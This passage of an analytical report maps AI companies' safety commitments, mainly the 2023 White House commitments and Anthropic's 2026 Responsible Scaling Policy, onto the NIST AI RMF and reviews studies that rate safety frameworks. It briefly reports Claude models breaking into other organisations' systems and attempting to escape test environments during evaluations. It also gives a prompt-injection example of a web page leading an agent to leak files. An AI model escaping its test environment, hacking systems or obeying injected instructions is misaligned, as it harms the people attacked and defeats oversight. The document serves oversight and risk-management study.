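A commitment that fits no cell needs attention too, because it may point to a gap in the framework.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and colleagues assigned their commitments both to the AI RMF and to the six phases of their lifecycle:

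| Commitment | AI RMF subcategories | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external security testing before release | Govern 2.1; Map 2.3 and 4.1; Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.7 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| 2. Sharing information on safety practices and attempts to defeat safeguards | Govern 4.2, 4.3, 5.1 and 5.2 | Several |
| 3. Protecting model weights from theft, including by insiders | None | Several |
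| 4. Ways for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Measure 3.1 and 3.3 | Operate and monitor |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Govern 4.2; Measure 2.9; Manage 3.2 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| 6. Public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Govern 4.2 and 4.3; Map 2.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 | Staged deployment |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Govern 4.2; Map 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2 | Plan and design |

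The 26 assignments touch 21 of the 72 subcategories, because some subcategories appear more than once. The last column below shows how many of the 11 subcategories on the Berkeley shortlist the commitments touch.

| Function | Categories touched | Subcategories touched | Shortlist touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 3 of 6 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 2 |
| Map | 4 of 5 | 8 of 18 | 1 of 3 |
| Measure | 3 of 4 | 7 of 22 | 1 of 2 |
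| Manage | 1 of 4 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
| All four | 11 of 19 | 21 of 72 | 4 of 11 |

Ee and colleagues concluded that the companies had promised a lot of testing without tying the results to any decision about deployment. They also found too little on monitoring and incident response after release, and on the governance that supports a culture of risk management. The White House never meant the commitments to be comprehensive, so these findings were suggestions for the next round of commitments or for legislation.

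Most of the commitments, when sorted by lifecycle phase, fall in the second half of development, and none is specific to data collection or training. Both the functional and lifecycle readings show the weakness in monitoring and response. Only the functional reading shows the missing risk culture, while the lifecycle reading is the only one to show the missing early work, such as removing dangerous material from training data. Ee and colleagues didn't attempt a threat-based reading because resources for it were too limited in 2023, but a developer could do one now with ATLAS.

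Ee and colleagues are inconsistent about Map 1. In the main text they list it as a category without any commitment, but in a footnote they count every Map category as covered. The assignments support the main text. The difference matters because Map 1 includes risk tolerance, which they later suggest developers set.

They also list Govern 2 as a gap, even though they assign the testing commitment to Govern 2.1. This is easier to defend, since the other two outcomes in Govern 2 have no commitments assigned to them and a promise to test models doesn't establish who is accountable for the results.

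### The commitment that fitted nowhere

The commitment to protect model weights has no subcategory listed beside it, yet Ee and colleagues give insider security as an example of what functional frameworks cover well. The two are compatible because the CSF, which covers insider security, is also a functional framework.

The nearest outcome in the AI RMF is Measure 2.7, under which a developer evaluates and documents its system's security. A company could achieve this outcome by honestly reporting that its security is poor.

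The count therefore leaves out one of the most important commitments on the list, which is to protect model weights. If all seven companies had dropped it, they would still have touched on 21 of 72 subcategories. A frontier developer should add the CSF's outcomes to its grid, and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile can help it identify the ones that matter most for AI.

### How a count can mislead

The most common error is to count a mention of an outcome as coverage of it. Ee and colleagues, following a NIST concept note, assigned watermarking to Manage 3.2, but that outcome is about monitoring the pre-trained models a developer uses. A company could watermark every image without ever monitoring those models. If a company could keep its promise and still fail to achieve the outcome, the cell is at best partly filled. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that checking for one subcategory in each category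 is a crude way to assess coverage.

Another error is to treat subcategories as separate achievements when a single measure covers many of them. The testing commitment covers seven subcategories, and for six of them it is the only commitment. If the companies stopped testing, the number of subcategories covered would fall from 21 to 15. If they also stopped public reporting, it would fall to 11, so two of the seven commitments account for almost half of the coverage.

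The check for depth can lead to the opposite mistake, counting separate commitments as layers of defence. Only three subcategories have more than one commitment. Govern 4.2, on documenting and communicating risks, has four, but they aren't four layers of defence, because a watermark can't make up for a missing report on a model's dangers. Ee and colleagues chose not to check the commitments for depth because the commitments were too brief.

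The cells also differ in importance. A company could write nine new documents and raise its total from 21 subcategories to 30 without deciding which test result would stop a release. The shortlist column is a better summary than the total, and its most useful entry is the zero beside Manage.

### Anthropic's policy of July 2026

Anthropic was one of the seven companies, so its current policy on catastrophic risks is a fair test of how much has changed. That policy, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The table below covers the eight categories that had no commitment in 2023. Its assignments are one reading of the policy, not made by Anthropic or by Ee and colleagues, and another analyst might place some items differently.

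| Category | What version 3.4 contains | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1: policies | Capability thresholds, internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check on procedure, but no inventory or retirement plan | Partly closed |
| Govern 3: workforce and oversight | Nothing on the mix of people who make risk decisions | Open |
| Govern 6: suppliers | A senior officer checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy | Open |
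| Map 1: context and tolerance | Descriptions of the main threats, but no stated level of acceptable risk | Partly closed |
| Measure 4: feedback on measurement | Internal criticism of each risk assessment, and outside review in some cases | Partly closed |
| Manage 1: decisions and responses | Named people decide on development and deployment after assessing the risks | Partly closed |
| Manage 2: unknown risks and shutdown | No procedure for either | Open |
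| Manage 4: monitoring and communication | Continual checks for ways around the safeguards, but no incident plan | Partly closed |

A 21-page policy naturally covers more than a short list of promises. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, so some cells, such as fairness, are empty by design. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, and a full analysis would have to include them.

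Risk culture, one of the three weaknesses of 2023, has improved most. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions, but staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and to someone other than that officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses its safeguards and the risks from its models. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version.

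Monitoring has improved too. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles. This would cover the data and training phases that the 2023 commitments neglected. Incident response remains a gap because the policy has no procedure for deactivating a model or notifying the people affected by an incident.

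Timing is another weakness. The policy doesn't require a new risk analysis before a large training run. If Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The policy touches on nine of the 11 subcategories in the Berkeley shortlist, while the White House commitments touch on four. The policy omits Manage 2.3, on unknown risks, and Manage 2.4, on shutdown, both of which mattered in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

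### When a filled cell gets weaker

It is harder to judge whether test results lead to decisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were in place. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

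The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

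Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

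Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but its promise is still weaker than before. At the higher thresholds, where a result once required stronger safeguards, the company may now respond by publishing an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk. If that explanation depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, which is a real check on the executives. But both versions of the promise fill Manage 1.1, so the number of filled subcategories would not change.

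An analyst who put Anthropic's security recommendation for the industry in the same cell as its own plan would also overstate what the company has promised. For its most dangerous threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, and that even employees with the most access be unable to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that threshold is to carry out ambitious security research and watch its logs for insider threats. The security standard it was applying in May 2025 excluded threats from sophisticated insiders.

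### A check against international standards

An analyst can check the result against a different measure. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. It goes through the stages of risk management and examines how well each company explained its choices, which a count of cells can't capture.

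They found that the companies tended to start from a fixed list of risks and said little about how they would find new ones. The frameworks rarely connected capability thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear how a company would combine the results of several tests into one judgement about risk. Aviation has a more explicit standard, which limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

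Ziosi and colleagues assessed Anthropic's 2025 policy, and version 3.4 has since addressed several of their criticisms. Each Risk Report must now give the criteria for choosing which risks to assess, discuss how effective the safeguards are, and analyse the remaining risk. But the thresholds still have no numbers for likelihood. Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't define "significantly". This suggests that the gap in Map 1 is only partly closed.

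Anthropic's 2025 policy stood out because, as Ziosi and colleagues noted, it linked each safety level to a defined set of safeguards. The company has also dropped this link for future levels because it found specific lists of controls too rigid. The new approach is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has done enough.

Ziosi and colleagues found that the general standards don't explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents and rarely include outside testing. The AI RMF has outcomes for both, so a developer that used only ISO 31000 could miss work the AI RMF would prompt.

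### Comparing the promises with practice

A cell can list a safeguard that isn't running. Anthropic's policy counts filters against biological and chemical weapons among its protections. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the bioweapon filters were off for those chats in a lapse that lasted 11 months. Anyone reading only the policy would have marked the safeguard as present. The policy's reporting rule did work, since the information came from Anthropic's own Risk Report, where the company must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described.

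A company's practice can also be better than its policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that hide important information. In October 2026, Anthropic said that METR had worked on several reviews over the previous year. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

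Similarly, after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic built a tool to detect attempts to escape a test environment, although the policy didn't require one. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the tool blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a human.

Some of this voluntary work becomes harder to abandon quietly once Anthropic describes it in a risk report, because Anthropic must then keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on monitoring during training and evaluations, the security of model weights, and review before internal deployment.

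The grid should therefore have a column showing whether each safeguard is planned, operating or tested. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties run that year. Before that date, the grid would have listed this work as planned.

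Each entry also needs a date, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The analyst should compare each new version with the previous one, because a company can close the gap between promise and practice by changing either one. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests.

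## Judging whether the approach reduces risk

Closing the gaps in a safety programme is worthwhile only if the programme prevents harm. For the functional approach, that depends on whether organisations adopt the AI RMF, whether they then do the work it describes, and whether that work makes harm less likely. Evidence of one is little evidence of the others, since a company can adopt the framework and change nothing, or work through every outcome in it with safeguards that fail. Most of the studies below examine whether companies do the work, and they rely heavily on what companies have published.

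### Whether organisations adopt the framework

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the AI RMF as widely adopted, which is plausible. But organisations can choose any of the 72 outcomes, so a survey's adoption rate would mean little without data on which outcomes each company had chosen.

Figures from 2022 show why the wording of such a survey matters. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites research on large companies in which 76% reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy on the subject. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. A survey that used the first measure to identify responsible companies would have found 38 times as many as one that used incident logs. The figures predate the AI RMF, which NIST published in 2023, so they aren't evidence about it. They also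 cover large companies in general, few of which build frontier models.

Adoption is easier to check for frontier safety frameworks, because a developer has either published one or not. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. These frameworks are separate from the AI RMF, though, and a company can adopt either without the other.

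### Whether they do the work

In 2023, Barrett, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley tested their profile for general-purpose AI on four models that were already public: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each model's developer had followed the guidance as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear where they found too little information (*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, 2023).

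The team applied its own guidance to other developers' finished models, using only public information. The trial could show that an outsider can apply the profile to a real model, and where public information is insufficient. It couldn't show what happened inside the companies, or whether the profile would have improved the models, since the developers hadn't been using it. Barrett and colleagues published a second retrospective trial, on newer models, alongside version 1.1 of the profile in January 2025. A trial in which a developer used the profile from the start of a project would be more informative than either.

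**Scoring a company against the AI RMF.** Dotan and colleagues built a maturity model, a scheme for grading how developed an organisation's practices are. Theirs has 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, that together cover all the AI RMF's subcategories. One reads: "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". The evaluator grades the company's work on each statement as low, medium or high in three respects:

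- coverage, meaning how much of the relevant work the company does
- robustness, meaning whether the work is regular, systematic and properly resourced, with trained staff, and adapts to change
- input diversity, meaning whether the company hears from a range of people inside and outside it

The grades combine into a score from 1 to 5. Suppose a developer tests the security of every model on a fixed schedule, with a good budget and trained staff, but only one internal team has a say in the tests. The developer gets two highs and a low for input diversity, which gives it a score of 3. If it brought in enough outside views to raise the low to a medium, it would score 4.

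The evaluator has to give evidence for each score, and can then average the scores for each function. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company with a strong Govern score and weak scores elsewhere may be writing policies that it largely doesn't implement. If Govern and Manage are strong but Map and Measure are weak, the company may be acting on risks it doesn't understand.

Averages can also hide the most important failure. If a company scored 5 on nine statements about Manage and 1 on a tenth about shutting a model down, its average would be 4.6. An evaluator could also skip Manage 4.1, on monitoring, for models still under test, because Dotan and colleagues, like NIST, treat it as relevant only after deployment.

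Dotan and colleagues tried the model on a convenience sample of startup leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, some of whom had worked on the AI RMF at NIST. They expect different evaluators to give very different scores. They chose to score how diligently a company works and not whether its efforts succeed, so a company that scores a 5 may still have a dangerous AI model.

**Rating the developers' frameworks.** Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups that roughly match NIST's four functions. The "peer ceiling" below is the score a developer would get by copying the best provision any company had for each criterion.

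| Group of criteria | Nearest function | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Map | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Map and Measure | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Manage | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Govern | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement, because someone in the industry has already written down good arrangements for most of it. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. On risk analysis, OpenAI had almost nothing to gain by copying its competitors, so developers will need new methods there.

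The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They took the criteria from a framework that SaferAI's own staff had helped to write. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree.

A more basic limit is that they rated promises, so a developer could score well for setting capability thresholds far too high to catch anything, or for making commitments it didn't keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Rankings also change with the evidence a rater accepts. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

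The tests a company has run are closer to its practice than its written policies are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers the tests run by eight developers. It records that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which is good practice because an earlier version may behave differently. It also records that Anthropic ran no evaluations for chemical risk. A reader who saw only a policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might well have assumed that it had. But a list of tests doesn't show whether the results affected a decision.

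### Whether harm falls

Some risks might remain even if a company achieved every outcome. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers audited the AI RMF and two European tools line by line for security weaknesses, and four industry experts checked the results. According to Cyber Science Lab's summary of the paper, the researchers identified 136 concerns and found that the AI RMF fails to address 69.23% of identified risks.

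That figure can't be a simple share of the 136 concerns, because 94 of them would be 69.12% and 95 would be 69.85%, so it must have a different base or be weighted. It also depends on how specific a framework has to be before it "addresses" a risk. Measure 2.7 covers the security of the whole system without naming particular attacks, and a company that did it well would look for many of them. The audit is a good reason to add a security framework and a threat database to the AI RMF, but it is a study of texts and can't show whether users of the framework suffer more or fewer attacks.

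*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the public AI Incident Database. The researchers used software to search the incident reports for signs of practices that the AI RMF and two EU laws call for. They found evidence of continuous monitoring in 9.4% of incidents. In 57.5%, somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred. Organisations had discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring.

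Mumtaz and colleagues judged that 87.5% of those 24 incidents at least partly complied with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered. But some of that difference is built in, because the test for compliance included how an incident was detected. The researchers also caution that 24 is a small sample and that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

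The study is even weaker as evidence about the AI RMF. Mumtaz and colleagues use "Manage 1" for monitoring and "Manage 4" for withdrawing a system, whereas NIST puts monitoring after release under Manage 4.1 and deactivation under Manage 2.4. Some of the incidents happened before the framework existed. A news report may also omit a company's monitoring because the journalist didn't ask about it. Above all, the study didn't compare users of the framework with non-users, and it left out malicious misuse, one of the main worries about frontier models.

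A better study would be hard to do because serious incidents are rare and there are few frontier developers. Suppose six developers used the framework fully and six didn't, and that using it halved a company's yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. Over five years, the non-users would have three incidents on average and the users 1.5. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need more than 400 company-years in each group, or about 70 years with these twelve companies.

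Cybersecurity could provide a larger sample, since many more organisations use the CSF. A fair study would have to separate the effect of the CSF from the kind of company that adopts it, because large companies and frequent targets have more reason to do so. It would also need to measure losses as well as breaches, because a company that improves its monitoring will discover intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded breaches can rise while it becomes safer. A good result would mostly support the parts of a frontier programme that protect computers and model weights. It would be weak evidence of whether a developer can judge what its model is able to do. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with functions for the practical reason that this approach had the most detailed guidance, not because they had found that it reduced harm.

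A developer can run experiments on its own procedures without waiting for an industry-wide study. It could introduce a new rule for escalating alerts in a randomly chosen half of its evaluation teams, then plant realistic test alerts in all of them and compare how long the two groups take to stop the run. The company can run these tests every week, so it would have an answer within months. Faster stops would be a much better sign of reduced risk than a completed policy, though they wouldn't prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

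### Three criticisms and how well the replies hold up

**Paperwork can satisfy many of the outcomes.** NIST words them to require documentation, which is much easier to produce than a working safeguard. Dotan and colleagues warn that poor implementation can become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes", and acknowledge that their own maturity model could be used to create one.

Reviewers need documents because they can't check work that left no record. But judging a company by the amount of its paperwork can give it too much credit or too little. A startup told Dotan and colleagues it was worried that evaluators would overlook its real safety work because it hadn't yet written company-wide policies. Reviewers therefore also need evidence of the work itself, even though any measure can be gamed, including direct measures of harm.

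*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that even a company that complies fully and sincerely may not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because the AI RMF doesn't lead to a licence. Aviation regulators, by contrast, issue certificates of airworthiness. The criticism is accurate, because Manage 1.1 requires a decision about whether to proceed but sets no standard for making it. But a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and if a regulator licensed frontier models with today's tests, the licence could become another piece of paperwork.

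**The AI RMF is not binding.** NIST recommends that development stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, but the company decides whether they are. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that a regulator should ideally make that judgement, after reviewing technical evidence and the company's safety culture and security. The Berkeley team largely agrees. In 2023 it called for mandatory standards and regulators with the power to enforce them. It took the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership that November as a sign that promises are fragile when they depend on executives' support.

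xAI is a good example of what can happen without an outside check. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, as Stelling and colleagues note. The final version of the framework, published that August, had no such thresholds.

Supporters of the framework can answer that laws such as California's now give published commitments some force. They can also cite Dotan and colleagues, who see an advantage in a voluntary framework because companies under less pressure to comply have less reason to fake it. But the first reply weakens the second, since a company gains more by satisfying a framework on paper when the framework carries more legal weight. Laws of this kind therefore need inspectors who can check companies' practices as well as their documents.

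**A framework for ordinary AI fits frontier AI badly.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which 29 researchers led from Oxford published in February 2026, is the most thorough statement of this criticism. It argues that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier AI and suit narrow systems. Its chapters on planning, identifying, analysing and evaluating risks list 30 open problems and sort each into one of three types:

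| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established risk management doesn't fit | 14 | How to combine very different risks into one judgement about a model |
| Experts broadly agree, but companies apply it poorly | 10 | How to make developers apply risk limits consistently |
| Experts don't agree | 6 | How to describe the effectiveness of safeguards with little history of use |

Techniques for finding hazards can be a bad fit for general-purpose AI models. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For "more pressure" in a chemical plant, they ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen next. This works because the plant has a set design, so engineers can consider how it might deviate from that design. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its behaviour can depend on the tools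 and instructions that a customer adds later.

Combining risks is just as difficult. Some industries let a company accept more of one risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. Applied carelessly to a frontier model, that rule could let a developer offset a higher risk of biological attack with a large reduction in fraud. The Oxford paper does not settle whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

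The uncertainty about safeguards is the most serious of these problems when judging whether the approach works. A developer can choose a response to a high-priority risk under Manage 1.3, document it well and still not know how much protection it provides, because many safeguards are too new to have a track record in real use.

Profiles such as Berkeley's two, which are usually offered in reply, adapt the framework and help a developer decide what to look for, but they can't supply missing science. Jessica Newman and Nada Madkour, who helped write the agent profile according to PPC Land, know this, having also worked on the Oxford paper.

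The Oxford team says its list of problems is illustrative, and that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it poorly. The team also left out monitoring, communication and record-keeping to keep the paper manageable, so the paper has little on much of Govern or Manage 4. Still, a third of the 30 problems are failures to apply what experts already broadly accept, and a developer can work on those now.

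The criticism therefore applies most strongly to Map and Measure. A company can give someone the authority to stop a training run without first settling how to estimate the risk of a biological attack. The SaferAI ratings fit this pattern, with a peer ceiling of 75% for governance and 28% for risk analysis. But they are only partly independent support, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both studies.

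### What a reviewer should ask to see

Someone reviewing a company's programme can't determine whether the framework reduces harm in general, but can check whether that company does the work the framework describes. The most useful records are those people produce while doing that work, because they are harder to invent afterwards than a policy.

| Function | Ask to see | Likely sign of paperwork |
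|---|---|---|
| Govern | The record of a dispute between the risk team and a product team, including who decided and why | A year of releases without a single recorded disagreement |
| Map | Dated versions of the risk list, and the reason for each change | A list that stays the same after a new capability or an incident |
| Measure | Full logs of one important test, including failed runs, and the exact model version tested | Only a summary, or results from a different version than the one released |
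| Manage | The timed log of an unannounced shutdown drill, and what the company changed afterwards | A shutdown plan that nobody has tried |

An organization can keep good records under each function and still fail to pass information between them. For example, the red team may find a weakness that the person deciding on release never hears about. To check for this, the reviewer can trace one serious risk through all four functions.

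For example, a malicious web page might make a customer's agent send private files to a stranger. The risk list should show when the company first identified this risk. A test report might then show that the attack succeeded in 3% of attempts. The release decision should cite that figure, name the person who accepted the remaining risk and state any conditions, such as requiring the customer's approval before the agent sends a file. Monitoring data should show whether these conditions are in force and how often such attacks have succeeded since. If the test report is dated after the release decision, the test can't have informed it.

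The reviewer should choose the risks, since the company would offer its best examples. Choosing at random from the full list gives the fairest picture, although the reviewer may also want to add the worst risks. A small sample is more useful for finding weaknesses in a programme than for confirming that it is strong, because even if 20 randomly chosen risks all have complete trails, as many as one in seven of the others could still have a broken one.

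For the most important decisions, the company should also be able to show the options it rejected. Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting which safeguards a developer considered and why it chose as it did. A record with only one option suggests somebody wrote it after making the decision. The reviewer can then separately interview the people named in the record and ask what would have changed their minds.

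When a record is missing, the reviewer should follow a rule from Dotan and colleagues and distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the work didn't happen. If there is no log of a shutdown drill, the team may have held the drill but not recorded it. The reviewer can ask the team to run another drill that afternoon.
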